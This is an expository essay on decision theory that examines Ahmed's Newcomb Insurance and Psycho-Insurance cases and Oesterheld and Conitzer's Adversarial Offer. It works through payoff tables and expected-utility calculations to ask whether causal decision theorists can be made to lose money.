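# Ahmed's Newcomb Insurance Case and Whether Causal Decision Theory Can Be Exploited

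## How do causal and evidential decision theory differ, and what counts as exploiting one of them?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. The usual rule is to maximise expected utility. For each act, the agent multiplies the value of every possible outcome by its probability and adds up the products, then chooses the act with the highest total. Causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT) both follow this rule but differ in the probabilities they use. According to CDT, an agent should choose the act it expects to cause the best results, holding fixed its beliefs about whatever the act cannot affect. According to EDT, an agent should choose the act that would be the best news, weighting each outcome by its probability given the act. Defenders of CDT are called causalists, and defenders of EDT are called evidentialists.

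Causal and evidential decision theory mostly agree. For example, both reject a student's argument that she may as well not study for an exam because the effort is wasted whether she passes or fails. Studying is evidence that she will pass, and it also helps her pass. The theories disagree only when an act is evidence of something good that it does nothing to cause.

In *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Ahmed (2014) uses situations of this sort to argue for EDT. He describes the argument in his preface as largely "schemes for extracting money" from people who think that causal beliefs have a special role in decisions. One of the book's cases is Newcomb Insurance, a two-stage problem in which an agent chooses boxes and then bets on whether a predictor foresaw the choice. Whether the agent can be said to lose money in this case depends on what counts as a loss.

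### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb Insurance is a variation on a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb, who devised it. An agent faces a transparent box with $1,000 in it and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A reliable predictor has already guessed what she will do, and put the million in the opaque box only if the guess was that she would one-box. The agent knows all this. The payoffs, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, are:

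| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Write K for a state of the world that the act cannot affect. Here there are two: the million is in the box, or it isn't. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, gives the two formulas in a matching form:

EDT: V(A) = Σ P(K | A) × u(A, K)

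CDT: U(A) = Σ P(K) × u(A, K)

The term u(A, K) is the value of doing A when K holds, and the sum runs over all the states. P(K | A) is the probability of the state given that the agent does A, so it takes in whatever the act reveals about the world. P(K) is the agent's probability for the state without that supposition. (Evidentialists don't normally define V by way of states outside the agent's control, because that notion is itself causal, but as Wells notes the definitions are equivalent.)

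Now let the predictor be right 90% of the time, whichever way the agent chooses. EDT gives:

V(one-box) = 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

V(two-box) = 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

So an evidentialist one-boxes, and would do so with a far worse predictor. With these payoffs anything better than 50.05% accuracy is enough.

For CDT, let p be the agent's probability that the million is in the box:

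U(one-box) = p × $1,000,000

U(two-box) = p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

The expected payoff of two-boxing is exactly $1,000 higher than that of one-boxing for every value of p. An agent who is already sure that she will two-box should set p at 0.1, which gives expected payoffs of $101,000 for two-boxing and $100,000 for one-boxing. The predictor's accuracy affects how much money she expects to get, but not what she should do.

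The causalist verdict also follows from causal dominance, which holds when one option is better than another in every state that the choice cannot affect. But appealing to dominance doesn't settle the dispute, because each side restricts the principle differently. The student's argument against studying shows that some restriction is necessary. According to Weirich's (2015) review of Ahmed's *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Ahmed allows dominance reasoning only where the acts are no evidence about the states, whereas causalists allow it wherever the acts don't influence the states. The causalist restriction therefore permits dominance reasoning in Newcomb's problem, and Ahmed's rules it out.

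### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers end up with the money, and they point this out to two-boxers. David Lewis, a two-boxer himself, reported their taunt in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981): "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?"

One way to turn the taunt into an argument is to claim that an option is rational if and only if it maximises expected return, and that one-boxing does so. Wells points out that "expected return" here means V, the quantity evidentialists maximise, so a causalist has no reason to accept the first premise. Wells thinks the taunt works better as an inference to the best explanation. People who follow EDT in Newcomb's problem are richer on average than people who follow CDT, and the best explanation is supposed to be that EDT is a better guide to action. Ahmed considers the argument strong.

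Causalists argue instead that one-boxers end up richer because they had better options. As Schwarz puts it in *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, the predictor gives evidentialists a choice between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, and causalists a choice between nothing and $1,000. Causalists take the larger sum they are offered, while evidentialists take the smaller. Lewis answered that two-boxers never had any choice about the million, because it was already unavailable when they chose.

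*Riches and Rationality*, Gallow's dialogue between a one-boxer called Erica and a two-boxer called Chloe, traces their disagreement to when it is fair to compare people's winnings. Chloe brings up an earlier game in which both boxes were transparent. A contestant called Fred saw a million dollars in the left-hand box, took only that box, and left $1,000 behind for no reason. He finished richer than Erica, who had found her left-hand box empty, yet both women think he chose badly, so ending up richer doesn't prove that someone chose rationally. Erica replies that Fred had different evidence from hers and was therefore making a different choice, whereas she and Chloe had the same options and evidence in the standard game. She thinks this makes it fair to compare their winnings, but Chloe thinks the boxes must also have held the same amount.

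Wells defends Chloe's side with a case called Bluecomb. The boxes are as before, but an observer fills the opaque one if the agent has blue eyes. Suppose that blue-eyed people tend to one-box and everyone else tends to two-box. The one-boxers will get rich, but nobody would credit their decisions for it. This shows that a gap in wealth can come entirely from a gap in opportunity. It is less clear that it shows the same about Newcomb's problem, because in Bluecomb an agent who knows her own eye colour learns nothing about the opaque box from her choice. Even EDT therefore recommends two-boxing in Bluecomb, as Wells says in a footnote. An evidentialist can agree with Wells about Bluecomb and still hold that the evidence a choice provides matters in cases where it provides some.

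Lewis called the matter a standoff and argued that it would remain one, because causalists can't answer the taunt with a mirror-image case in which a predictor announces that he will reward whatever choice is irrational according to EDT. Once the agent believes the announcement, making that choice becomes excellent news, so it is no longer irrational according to EDT, and the case is contradictory. Bales also concludes in *Richness and rationality* that the taunt leaves the dispute over CDT unresolved.

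Wells gives a simple example of a fair comparison. A coin toss decides whether a box contains a check for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000, and the agent can either take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. Those who take it for free gain $1,000 on average, and those who pay lose $2,000. Everyone had the same chances, so the difference must come from their choices. A critic who wants to argue against CDT from how much money causalists make therefore needs a case in which the causalist makes less than she herself could have made by choosing differently, with the contents of the boxes held fixed.

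### The could-have-done-better principle

Causalists make that kind of comparison when they criticise one-boxing. They argue that even if the million is there, the one-boxer would have had another $1,000 by taking both boxes. Ahmed takes this reasoning to rest on the general principle that an option is irrational if you know it makes you worse off, in your actual situation, than some identifiable alternative would have (page 202 of the book, as reported by Weirich).

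The principle applies only when the better alternative is identifiable. Someone who buys one lottery ticket knows that another ticket would probably have done better, but she doesn't know which, so the principle doesn't rule out her purchase. The one-boxer knows which alternative would leave her better off, even before she chooses and without knowing what is in the box.

Ahmed then assumes that anyone who accepts the principle for single choices must also accept it for sequences, so that a series of choices is irrational if you know that it leaves you worse off than some identifiable other series would have. Newcomb Insurance depends on that assumption and on how an agent partway through a series ought to think about the rest of it.

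### Choosing in stages

A series of choices can turn out badly even if each one looks right when the agent makes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) calls this a "dynamic choice problem". The standard example is Ulysses, who has to sail past the Sirens on his way home. He would most like to sail past untied, hear the song and carry on, but the song will make him want to stay on the island for good.

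A naïve, or myopic, chooser ignores this. He treats every path as open to him and sets off on the one he now likes best, so a naïve Ulysses sails untied and never gets home. A sophisticated chooser works backwards. He predicts what he will want at each later point, rules out the paths he won't follow, and chooses among the rest, so a sophisticated Ulysses has the crew tie him to the mast. A resolute chooser settles on the best plan at the start and sticks to it, even when a later choice in the plan no longer looks attractive. This would not rescue Ulysses, because his desires themselves change along the way.

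In a variant of Newcomb's problem that Wells discusses, the agent may look inside the opaque box for free before choosing, or pay a fee to choose without looking. An evidentialist who has looked will take both boxes whatever she saw, since her choice now gives her no evidence about the contents. A naïve evidentialist looks, planning to one-box, but then takes both and averages $101,000. A sophisticated one foresees this and will pay up to $799,000 not to look, which is the difference between $101,000 and the $900,000 she would average by one-boxing without looking. A resolute one looks for free, one-boxes regardless and averages $900,000, though she will sometimes knowingly take an empty box and leave $1,000 behind.

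That last result shows what people find odd about resolute choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* raises the question of what it could mean to choose against one's preferences for the sake of an earlier plan. If the agent cares about keeping to plans, her preferences should already reflect that. If she can't depart from the plan, the later "choice" isn't really a choice. The entry therefore assumes, as many writers do, that rational agents are sophisticated.

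### Less than one could have had, a loss on average, a sure loss

Saying that a theory "loses money" may only mean that the agent gains less than she could have. One-boxers make this complaint about two-boxers, and causalists reply that two-boxers could not have had more in their actual situation. The complaint is harder to dismiss in cases like Newcomb Insurance, where the agent follows a dominated sequence, a series of choices that pays less than another available series whatever the predictor predicted. Such an agent can still finish with more money than she started with.

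An expected loss is worse. The agent loses money on average, though not on every occasion. This happens in Adversarial Offer, a problem in which a causalist pays for a box that is probably empty. However, as Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) acknowledge in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, causalists and evidentialists disagree about how to calculate an expectation. The same purchase can therefore be a loss by V and a gain by U.

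A sure loss avoids that difficulty, since the weighting of outcomes doesn't matter if all of them are negative. A Dutch book is a set of deals, each acceptable to the agent when offered, that together guarantee a loss. A closely related scheme, the money pump, exploits agents with circular preferences. Suppose Alex prefers computer A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a dollar for each improvement. Starting with computer C and $100, Alex trades up to B, then to A, then to C again, ending with the original computer and $97.

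These complaints are easy to confuse because the literature doesn't always use distinct terms for them. The encyclopedia's *Decision Theory*, for example, describes a "sure loss" as choosing a strategy that is surely worse than another the agent might have chosen. That description fits both Alex's case and a dominated sequence that ends in profit.

Oesterheld and Conitzer say that an agent voluntarily loses money only if she could have walked away without losing anything. They require this, rather than just a shortfall, partly because shortfalls are too easy to construct. For any decision theory, one can invent a problem that pays people for using a different one, and no theory could do best in all such problems. Their practical reason is that a causalist might dismiss Newcomb's problem on the grounds that she will never meet a predictor with a million dollars to give away, but if causalists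 would willingly hand over money, somebody has an incentive to set up the situation.

The ordinary Newcomb problem doesn't meet the requirement. A two-boxer gains at least $1,000, and charging her to play won't turn this into a loss. She can foresee that she will two-box and that the opaque box will be empty, so, as Oesterheld and Conitzer observe, she would refuse to pay more than $1,000 to play. That figure assumes a near-perfect predictor. If the predictor were right 90% of the time, she would pay up to $101,000, which is also what she would collect on average.

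## What happens in Newcomb Insurance, and what does Ahmed conclude from it?

Newcomb Insurance begins with a smaller version of Newcomb's problem. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor expected the agent to one-box and nothing if the predictor expected her to two-box. After choosing, but before opening the opaque box, she must bet on whether the prediction was right. A bet that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. Weirich reports these payoffs from Ahmed's book, and Schwarz uses the same ones.

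Adding the contents of the opaque box to the result of the bet gives a total for each of the four possible sequences:

| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One-box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| One-box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Two-box, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Two-box, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

For example, if the predictor expected an agent to one-box, but she two-boxes and bets "wrong", she gets $100 from the box and $75 from the bet, for a total of $175.

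Since the transparent box is empty, a causalist who faced only the first stage would be indifferent between one-boxing and two-boxing. An evidentialist would one-box, because doing so is evidence that she will get the $100. The causalist has a reason to care how many boxes she takes only because of the bet.

If the agent bets on "wrong" rather than "right", she gets $50 more if she wins and loses $50 less if she loses. Suppose she switches both her choice of boxes and her bet. The money in the opaque box stays the same, because it depends only on the prediction. Whether she wins her bet also stays the same, because a prediction that is right about one choice of boxes is wrong about the other. Each of the two sequences that include a bet on "right" therefore pays exactly $50 less than the opposite sequence, whatever the predictor expected, so both are dominated.

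### Why a causalist ends up $50 short

Take the bet first, since a sophisticated chooser works backwards. If the agent thinks the prediction was right with probability r, the two bets are worth:

Bet "right": 25r − 75(1 − r) = 100r − 75

Bet "wrong": 75(1 − r) − 25r = 75 − 100r

Betting "right" is better if r is above 75%. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, betting "right" gains $15 on average and betting "wrong" loses $15. Causalists and evidentialists agree about this, because the prediction concerned only the boxes and the bet is no evidence about that prediction.

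At the first stage, a sophisticated causalist foresees that she will bet "right". Let p be her probability that the predictor expected her to one-box. Then:

U(one-box) = 125p − 75(1 − p) = 200p − 75

U(two-box) = 25

She one-boxes if p is above 50% and two-boxes if it is below. In either case, if she bets "right", she gets $50 less than she would have got by making the other box choice and betting "wrong". For example, if she two-boxes and bets "right", she collects $25, when one-boxing and betting "wrong" would have paid $75.

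The two-boxer is certain to finish $25 ahead, so she makes no net loss, and whoever runs the game has to pay her. A causalist who one-boxes can lose $75 if the predictor has made a mistake, but she expects to gain $105 if she puts p at 90%.

Ahmed's book also discusses myopic and resolute choice, but these other ways of choosing in stages don't help much. A myopic causalist sees that both sequences with a bet on "right" are dominated, so she starts on one of the others. If p is above 50% she two-boxes, hoping for $175, and if it is below 50% she one-boxes, counting on a certain $75. These are the opposite of the sophisticated causalist's choices. But she then changes her mind and bets "right", so she also ends up $50 short. A resolute causalist would stick to "wrong" and avoid the dominated sequences. With a 90% reliable predictor, though, she would knowingly take a bet that loses $15 on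 average instead of one that gains $15.

The calculation treats p as given, but p depends on what the agent expects to do. Schwarz makes this point in *A dutch book against CDT?* about Psycho-Insurance, a related case of Ahmed's. An agent may start deliberating with almost any opinion about the prediction, but as she becomes convinced that she will choose an option, she should also become convinced that the predictor foresaw it. In Newcomb Insurance this makes both options ratifiable, meaning that each still looks best by CDT's standard once the agent supposes that she will choose it. An agent who is sure she will one-box should put p at 90%, which makes one-boxing worth $105 to her and two-boxing $25. An agent who is sure she will two-box should put p at 10%, which gives one-boxing an expected loss of $55.

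Causalists disagree about which options are permissible when several are ratifiable. What Schwarz calls "permissive CDT" allows any of them, while "best-equilibrium CDT" allows only the one with the highest expected payoff given that the agent chooses it. He prefers the best-equilibrium view, which here favours one-boxing ($105 against $25) whatever the agent's initial opinion. One-boxing makes her richer on average, but her sequence of choices is still dominated.

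Schwarz also raises a doubt about working backwards. Before two-boxing, the agent has to consider how she would bet if she one-boxed instead, and the calculation above assumes that she would bet "right". But suppose she is already sure that she will two-box and that the opaque box is empty. If she were to one-box, she might well still think that the box was empty and that the predictor had made a mistake. She would then bet "wrong" and get $75, so one-boxing would look better than two-boxing. Similarly, an agent who is sure she will one-box would be tempted to two-box, for $175 instead of $125. Schwarz thinks it is debatable whether this is the right way to handle the supposition, but if it is, neither choice of boxes is stable.

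Even so, whichever boxes she took, she would then know what she had done and, trusting the predictor, would bet "right". Both sequences with that bet are dominated. She could avoid a dominated sequence only if she doubted that the predictor can foresee what she does when she acts without having made up her mind.

Evidentialists choose a dominated sequence too. At 90% reliability the four sequences have these values by EDT's standard:

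| Sequence | Average payoff according to EDT |
|---|---|
| One-box, bet "right" | $105 |
| One-box, bet "wrong" | $75 |
| Two-box, bet "right" | $25 |
| Two-box, bet "wrong" | −$5 |

An evidentialist therefore one-boxes and bets "right", although two-boxing and betting "wrong" would have paid $50 more whatever the prediction was. So if following a dominated sequence is irrational, EDT leads agents to act irrationally, just as CDT does. Ahmed can accept this result because he doesn't think this kind of dominance matters when the agent's choices are evidence about the prediction, and he intends Newcomb Insurance as a problem for people who think it does.

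### Ahmed's argument

Ahmed uses the case against causalists who rely on the could-have-done-better principle. As Weirich reports it, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. The usual case for two-boxing in Newcomb's problem rests on the could-have-done-better principle.
2. Anyone who accepts the principle for single choices must also accept it for sequences of choices.
3. In Newcomb Insurance, CDT leads to a sequence that the agent knows to be worse than an identifiable alternative.
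4. So causalists can't use the principle to defend two-boxing.

If Ahmed's argument works, causalists lose what is probably their most persuasive reason for two-boxing and would have to defend two-boxing another way. This conclusion is narrower than the claim that CDT is false.

The claim about Newcomb Insurance itself seems correct. The agent can identify the better sequence from the table without knowing what the predictor expected, whereas a lottery player can't identify the winning ticket before the draw.

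Schwarz accepts that the simplest argument for two-boxing relies on something like the could-have-done-better principle. But a causalist doesn't have to assume the principle for single choices, because it follows from CDT's formula. If one act pays more than another in every state that the agent can't affect, its U is higher whatever probabilities she gives those states. The principle doesn't follow for sequences, because the formula compares only the options available at the time of choice, and in Newcomb Insurance the agent chooses boxes first and a bet later.

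Weirich uses this difference to reject the extension to sequences. An agent directly controls her options in a single decision but only indirectly controls a sequence of decisions. Rationality requires her to compare an option she directly controls with its alternatives, but a sequence is rational if each choice in it is rational, so she doesn't have to compare it with other sequences. At the first stage of Newcomb Insurance, the agent can't ensure that she will bet "wrong", and at the second stage she can't change how many boxes she took, so there is no moment at which she turns down the extra $50. The one-boxer in Newcomb's problem, by contrast, could have had another $1,000 by choosing differently at that moment.

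Ahmed anticipated this kind of reply, and doubted that causalists have any motive for it beyond saving their theory (page 211). His doubt has some force in this case. Nobody prevents the agent from betting "wrong", and her desires, unlike those of Ulysses, don't change on the way. Only her own later judgement that "right" is the better bet keeps her from the better sequence. It is a little strange for her to treat that judgement as an external obstacle when she already agrees with it.

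Still, Weirich had already defended the distinction in a 2010 book on collective rationality, and other philosophers have reached similar views through different arguments. DiGiovanni's *Against dynamic consistency* appeals to Brian Hedden's "time-slice rationality", on which a person at different times is no more a unified decision-maker than a group of different people. A person's earlier and later selves mostly share values, but they have different evidence, and neither's point of view is privileged. This fits Newcomb Insurance quite well, because when the agent bets, she knows which boxes she took, which she didn't know when she was choosing. Gallow's *Escaping the Cycle* also defends causalists whose choices are each rational but together turn out badly.

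If a sequence of choices is only ever as irrational as the choices in it, then a series of deals that leaves someone poorer can't by itself show that she was wrong to make them. A causalist who gives these replies to Ahmed must therefore be equally willing to accept worse results than missing out on $50. That seems tolerable in Newcomb Insurance, where she makes money, and I would not expect the case on its own to move a causalist who already thinks that rationality applies to one choice at a time.

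Another reason to doubt the premise about sequences is that each of the two undominated sequences looks best only to an agent who expects not to follow it, which makes it unratifiable. Two-boxing and betting "wrong" looks best if the predictor probably expected one-boxing, but an agent who means to two-box should think that the predictor probably expected two-boxing. Likewise, one-boxing and betting "wrong" looks best if the predictor probably expected two-boxing, which an agent who means to one-box should doubt. So a causalist who rejects both dominated and unratifiable sequences has none of the four left.

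### Adding a coin toss

Schwarz gives her something she can settle on. In his version, called Newcomb Insurance With A Coin, the agent may also toss a fair coin at the first stage and let it decide how many boxes she takes. The predictor infallibly foresees whether she will one-box, two-box or toss the coin, but can't foresee how the coin will land. The bets are the same as before. The coin adds two plans to the original four, and the table gives their average payoffs over the two ways the coin can land:

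| Plan | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One-box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| One-box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Two-box, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Two-box, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |
| Toss the coin, bet "right" | $75 | −$25 |
| Toss the coin, bet "wrong" | $125 | $25 |

If the agent can choose a whole plan at once, the only ratifiable plan is to toss the coin and bet "wrong". If she intends to do this, she should think it equally likely that the predictor expected one-boxing or two-boxing, so the plan is worth $75 to her, the average of $125 and $25. No other plan is worth more at those odds. An agent who intends to one-box and bet "right" should be certain that the opaque box holds $100, and would then prefer to two-box and bet "wrong" for $175, so her original plan is not ratifiable.

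Now suppose she makes the two choices separately. If she one-boxes, she will be sure that the predictor foresaw it, so she will bet "right" and collect $125. If she two-boxes, she will also bet "right" and collect $25. If she tosses the coin, she will bet "wrong" and collect $75 on average. All three options are ratifiable at the first stage, given how she expects to bet afterwards. According to best-equilibrium CDT, she should take the most valuable one, so she one-boxes and bets "right". Her acts would therefore differ from the plan she would choose.

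This violates a principle many people find attractive, which is that if an agent could rationally choose a plan, she could also rationally carry it out one step at a time. Permissive CDT doesn't violate it here, because it allows her to toss the coin at the first stage, after which betting "wrong" is the rational choice.

Most of the literature discusses a different principle of dynamic consistency. It requires only that, if a plan is choosable at the start, the rest of it remains choosable after the agent carries out the earlier steps. The coin case satisfies this, since an agent who has tossed the coin should go on to bet "wrong". Schwarz proves that permissive CDT always satisfies it, and constructs a case with two buttons in which best-equilibrium CDT does not. In this case, an infallible predictor has foreseen which buttons the agent will press. If the predictor foresaw that she would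 press only the first, she gets $15 for pressing neither and $12 for anything else. Otherwise she gets $10 for pressing both and nothing for anything else.

Pressing both buttons is the only ratifiable plan. Pressing only the first isn't ratifiable, because an agent who expected to do so would see that she could get $15 by pressing neither. Once she has pressed the first button, though, she can no longer get the $15. Stopping there is now ratifiable and worth $12, compared with $10 for pressing the second button too. An agent who follows best-equilibrium CDT will therefore abandon the only plan she could have chosen at the start.

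Schwarz doesn't find this troubling, since he sees little reason why an agent's attitude to a plan should stay the same while she carries it out, if carrying it out was irrational. Other decision theories also face this difficulty. *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024) argues that, under the assumptions about belief that make both CDT and EDT dynamically inconsistent, every decision theory that satisfies two attractive postulates has much the same problem.

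In the coin case, the agent does better with less control. She gets $125 if she makes her choices one at a time, but averages only $75 if she can fix both at once. Ulysses, by contrast, gets home because he can bind himself in advance.

Schwarz explains the difference by separating how well the agent does in a given situation from which situation she is likely to be in. Whatever is in the opaque box, tossing the coin and betting "wrong" is at least as good as one-boxing and betting "right". If the box holds $100, both plans average $125. If it is empty, the coin plan averages $25, while one-boxing and betting "right" loses $75. But an agent who can choose whole plans can't rationally intend to one-box, and the predictor knows this, so her box has only a 50% chance of holding the $100. An agent who makes the choices separately can intend to one-box and be certain that her box holds the $100.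 Under some further assumptions about how agents foresee their own later choices, Schwarz shows that the same explanation covers every case in which best-equilibrium CDT recommends a plan but not the acts that make it up.

He also says that an agent who could bind her later choice should not do so, but this is hard to reconcile with CDT. If she were certain that the $100 was in the box, she could expect $175 from binding herself to two-box and bet "wrong", but only $125 from one-boxing and leaving the bet open. A causalist with this power would therefore have a reason to use it, even though she would have been better off if the predictor had known that she lacked it.

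## In which cases does a causal decision theorist actually lose money?

In Newcomb Insurance a causalist misses out on $50 but can still finish ahead. The last chapter of Ahmed's book contains a related problem, Psycho-Insurance (pages 226–233), in which she can finish behind. The agent first decides whether to press a button. Pressing costs her $1 if the predictor expected her to press it, and wins her $1 if the predictor expected her not to. Before she learns what the prediction was, she may stake $1.50 to win $0.50 on its being right. The four possible sequences pay:

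| | Predictor expected her to press | Predictor expected her not to press |
|---|---|---|
| Press, bet | −$0.50 | −$0.50 |
| Press, don't bet | −$1.00 | $1.00 |
| Don't press, bet | −$1.50 | $0.50 |
| Don't press, don't bet | $0 | $0 |

Pressing the button and betting loses 50 cents for certain, because the button pays $1 when the bet loses $1.50 and costs $1 when the bet wins 50 cents. Doing neither loses nothing, so it dominates doing both. Betting without pressing can make a profit, but pressing without betting dominates it, paying 50 cents more whatever the predictor expected.

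### When a causalist presses the button

As in Newcomb Insurance, betting that the prediction was right is worthwhile if it is more than 75% likely to be right. With a predictor who is right 90% of the time the bet gains 30 cents on average, so causalists and evidentialists both take it. A sophisticated causalist foresees this while she is deciding about the button. Let p be her probability that the predictor expected her to press:

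U(press) = −0.5

U(don't press) = −1.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5 − 2p

If p is above 50%, the causal decision theorist presses the button and loses 50 cents for certain. If p is below 50%, she doesn't press it and bets. This sequence of choices is dominated, but it will probably earn her 50 cents.

Ahmed counts both outcomes against CDT. Schwarz reports that Ahmed calls the certain loss a "diachronic Dutch Book", meaning a Dutch book whose deals come at different times. In the other outcome, which Weirich describes, the objection is the same as in Newcomb Insurance: the agent could have done better by pressing the button and not betting. Ahmed thinks she should bet without pressing the button, as EDT recommends. He objects only that causalists can't consistently approve of a dominated sequence.

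He also argues that CDT is dynamically inconsistent here, because a causalist who could choose a whole plan would choose one without the bet, but would want to bet when the time came. Schwarz replies that neither of the plans without the bet is ratifiable, just as in Newcomb Insurance. A causalist who planned to do nothing, for example, should expect that pressing would win her $1.

The certain loss is also easier to escape than Ahmed suggests. An agent who is sure she won't press should put p at 10%, which makes not pressing worth 30 cents. Best-equilibrium CDT therefore tells her not to press, whatever she believed when she started deliberating. Permissive CDT seems to allow pressing, since an agent who is sure she will press should put p at 90%, and not pressing then seems to cost her $1.30. Schwarz doubts even this, for the same reason as in Newcomb Insurance. If she didn't press, she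 might think the predictor had made a mistake, and would then turn down the bet and lose nothing.

Newcomb Insurance can produce a guaranteed loss if the sums in the boxes are changed. Spencer, in *An argument against causal decision theory*, puts $10 in the transparent box and either $50 or a $50 debt in the opaque one, and leaves the bets as they were. Whatever the prediction was, two-boxing and betting "right" now loses $15, while one-boxing and betting "wrong" gains $25. A sophisticated causalist takes the $15 loss if she thinks it less than 55% likely that the predictor expected one-boxing. Spencer rejects CDT for other reasons, but he doesn't think this case refutes it. He compares the agent's earlier and later selves to two players in a prisoner's dilemma, who do badly as a pair even though each chooses reasonably.

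In both problems the loss depends on what the causalist believes about the prediction, but it doesn't in a case that Gallow describes in a comment on Schwarz's post about dynamic consistency. The agent takes one of three boxes, A, B or C, for free. She may then keep it or pay $60 to swap it for the next one in the cycle, with A following C. A predictor has foreseen which box she will end up with and left it empty. The predictor has also put $100 in the next box and a bill for $100 in the one after that.

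Suppose she takes A, and let x be her probability that she will keep it. If she does, the predictor has put $100 in B. If she doesn't, B is empty and the bill is in A. So:

U(keep A) = 0x − 100(1 − x) = 100x − 100

U(swap for B) = 100x + 0(1 − x) − 60 = 100x − 60

Swapping looks $40 better for every value of x, so she pays $60 for an empty box that she could have taken for free at the start. Schwarz agrees that CDT requires the swap if the predictor can foresee what she does even when she acts without having decided.

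A causalist can still give Weirich's reply to all of these cases, because each involves two choices, but that reply does not work against a loss from a single choice.

### Adversarial Offer

Oesterheld and Conitzer constructed such a case. A seller offers two boxes, B1 and B2, for $1 each, and the buyer may take one of them or neither. The day before, the seller predicted what the buyer would do and put $3 in each box that she expected the buyer not to take. Both of them believe that the prediction is 75% likely to be right. After subtracting the price, the buyer's results are:

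| | Seller expected her to buy B1 | Seller expected her to buy B2 | Seller expected her to buy neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy B1 | −$1 | $2 | $2 |
| Buy B2 | $2 | −$1 | $2 |
| Buy neither | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Whichever box she buys, it has only a 25% chance of containing money. She pays $1 and gets back 0.25 × $3 = $0.75 on average, so she loses an average of $0.25 per purchase. Under EDT, she should buy neither box.

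CDT tells her to buy one. Call her probabilities for the three predictions p₁ (she buys B1), p₂ (she buys B2) and p₀ (she buys neither). B1 holds $3 unless the seller expected her to buy B1, and likewise for B2, so:

P(money in B1) = p₀ + p₂

P(money in B2) = p₀ + p₁

The two probabilities add up to 2p₀ + p₁ + p₂, which equals 1 + p₀ because p₀ + p₁ + p₂ = 1. This sum is at least 1, so at least one box has a 50% chance or better of holding the $3. By CDT's standard, that box is worth at least $1.50, which is at least $0.50 more than its price.

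This holds whatever the buyer believes about the prediction. If she thinks the seller probably expected her to buy B1, B2 looks like a bargain, but if she then starts to lean towards B2, B1 looks like the bargain instead. She can also foresee that she will regret her purchase. Once she has paid, she will treat her choice as evidence about the prediction and agree with the seller that the box is probably empty, with an expected value of only 75 cents.

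The causalist buys because buying has higher expected utility under CDT's formula. If this is a mistake, it isn't an error about dominance. Neither purchase is better than declining in every column of the table, so causal dominance doesn't require her to buy. Buying doesn't clearly violate the could-have-done-better principle either, since she knows that one of the boxes has money in it but not which, much like someone choosing a lottery ticket.

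Declining looks odd from her point of view too. If the seller expected her to decline, both boxes are full, so a buyer who declines has probably passed up two boxes containing $6 in total, and could have bought one of them, with $3 inside, for $1. A causalist therefore can't simply resolve to buy nothing, because the more firmly she expects to decline, the better both boxes look.

The causalist has two fewer excuses in this case than in Newcomb Insurance. She makes only one choice, so she can't say that each of her choices was fine and only the sequence was bad. She also can't say that the predictor gave her poor options, as two-boxers do in Newcomb's problem, because she could have refused at no cost.

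Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the buyer is risk-neutral, caring only about the average payoff and not about how uncertain it is. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, argues that a risk-averse version of CDT can play safe in several problems of this kind. A buyer who dislikes risk enough might refuse an even chance of losing $1 or gaining $2. But a seller who predicts well can afford to offer a larger prize. At 90% accuracy, she could put almost $10 in the boxes and still profit, and the buyer would have to turn down what she sees as an even chance of losing $1 or gaining nearly $9.

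### Paying to avoid the offer

The buyer in Adversarial Offer loses money on average, but she sometimes wins $2. She would lose her dollar every time if the seller could predict her perfectly, but Oesterheld and Conitzer wanted a case where the loss is certain even without perfect prediction.

Letting the buyer return the box for a small fee doesn't make a sophisticated buyer lose money. Once she had bought the box, she would think it was probably empty and would pay to return it. She foresees this, so she doesn't buy it.

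Oesterheld and Conitzer instead add a choice before the boxes are offered. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, the buyer can pay the seller $0.20 to cancel Tuesday's offer. The buyer knows all of this and can't commit on Monday to what she will do on Tuesday.

On Monday, a causalist knows that she will buy a box on Tuesday if she gets the chance, even if she doesn't know which one. She predicts that purchase as she would predict anyone else's. The box she buys has a 25% probability of containing money, so her expected return is 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25. Paying $0.20 to avoid the Tuesday offer is better than that, so she pays. She is certain to lose money, although she could have kept it all by refusing both offers.

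The loss comes from following CDT on Tuesday, not from following it on Monday. An evidentialist who knew she would follow CDT on Tuesday would also, sensibly, pay the $0.20. Even the seller would prefer that the buyer refuse Monday's offer, because the seller expects to make $0.25 from the boxes.

Some philosophers would object to calling this a Dutch book, because the bookmaker in a Dutch book must know no more than the customer, and this seller knows what she predicted. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that somebody else could make the prediction, fill the boxes and give them to the seller closed. The seller would then have no private information, and the buyer would still pay.

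However, the certain loss requires two choices, so a causalist who refuses to judge sequences of choices can reply as she does to Newcomb Insurance. She can't give that reply to Adversarial Offer on its own, which involves only one choice, but there she loses money only on average.

### Independent versions

Several people independently made similar arguments. Stuart Armstrong published an almost identical problem online, in which a causalist keeps playing a guessing game against a near-perfect predictor and keeps losing. Abram Demski and Spencer constructed related two-stage cases.

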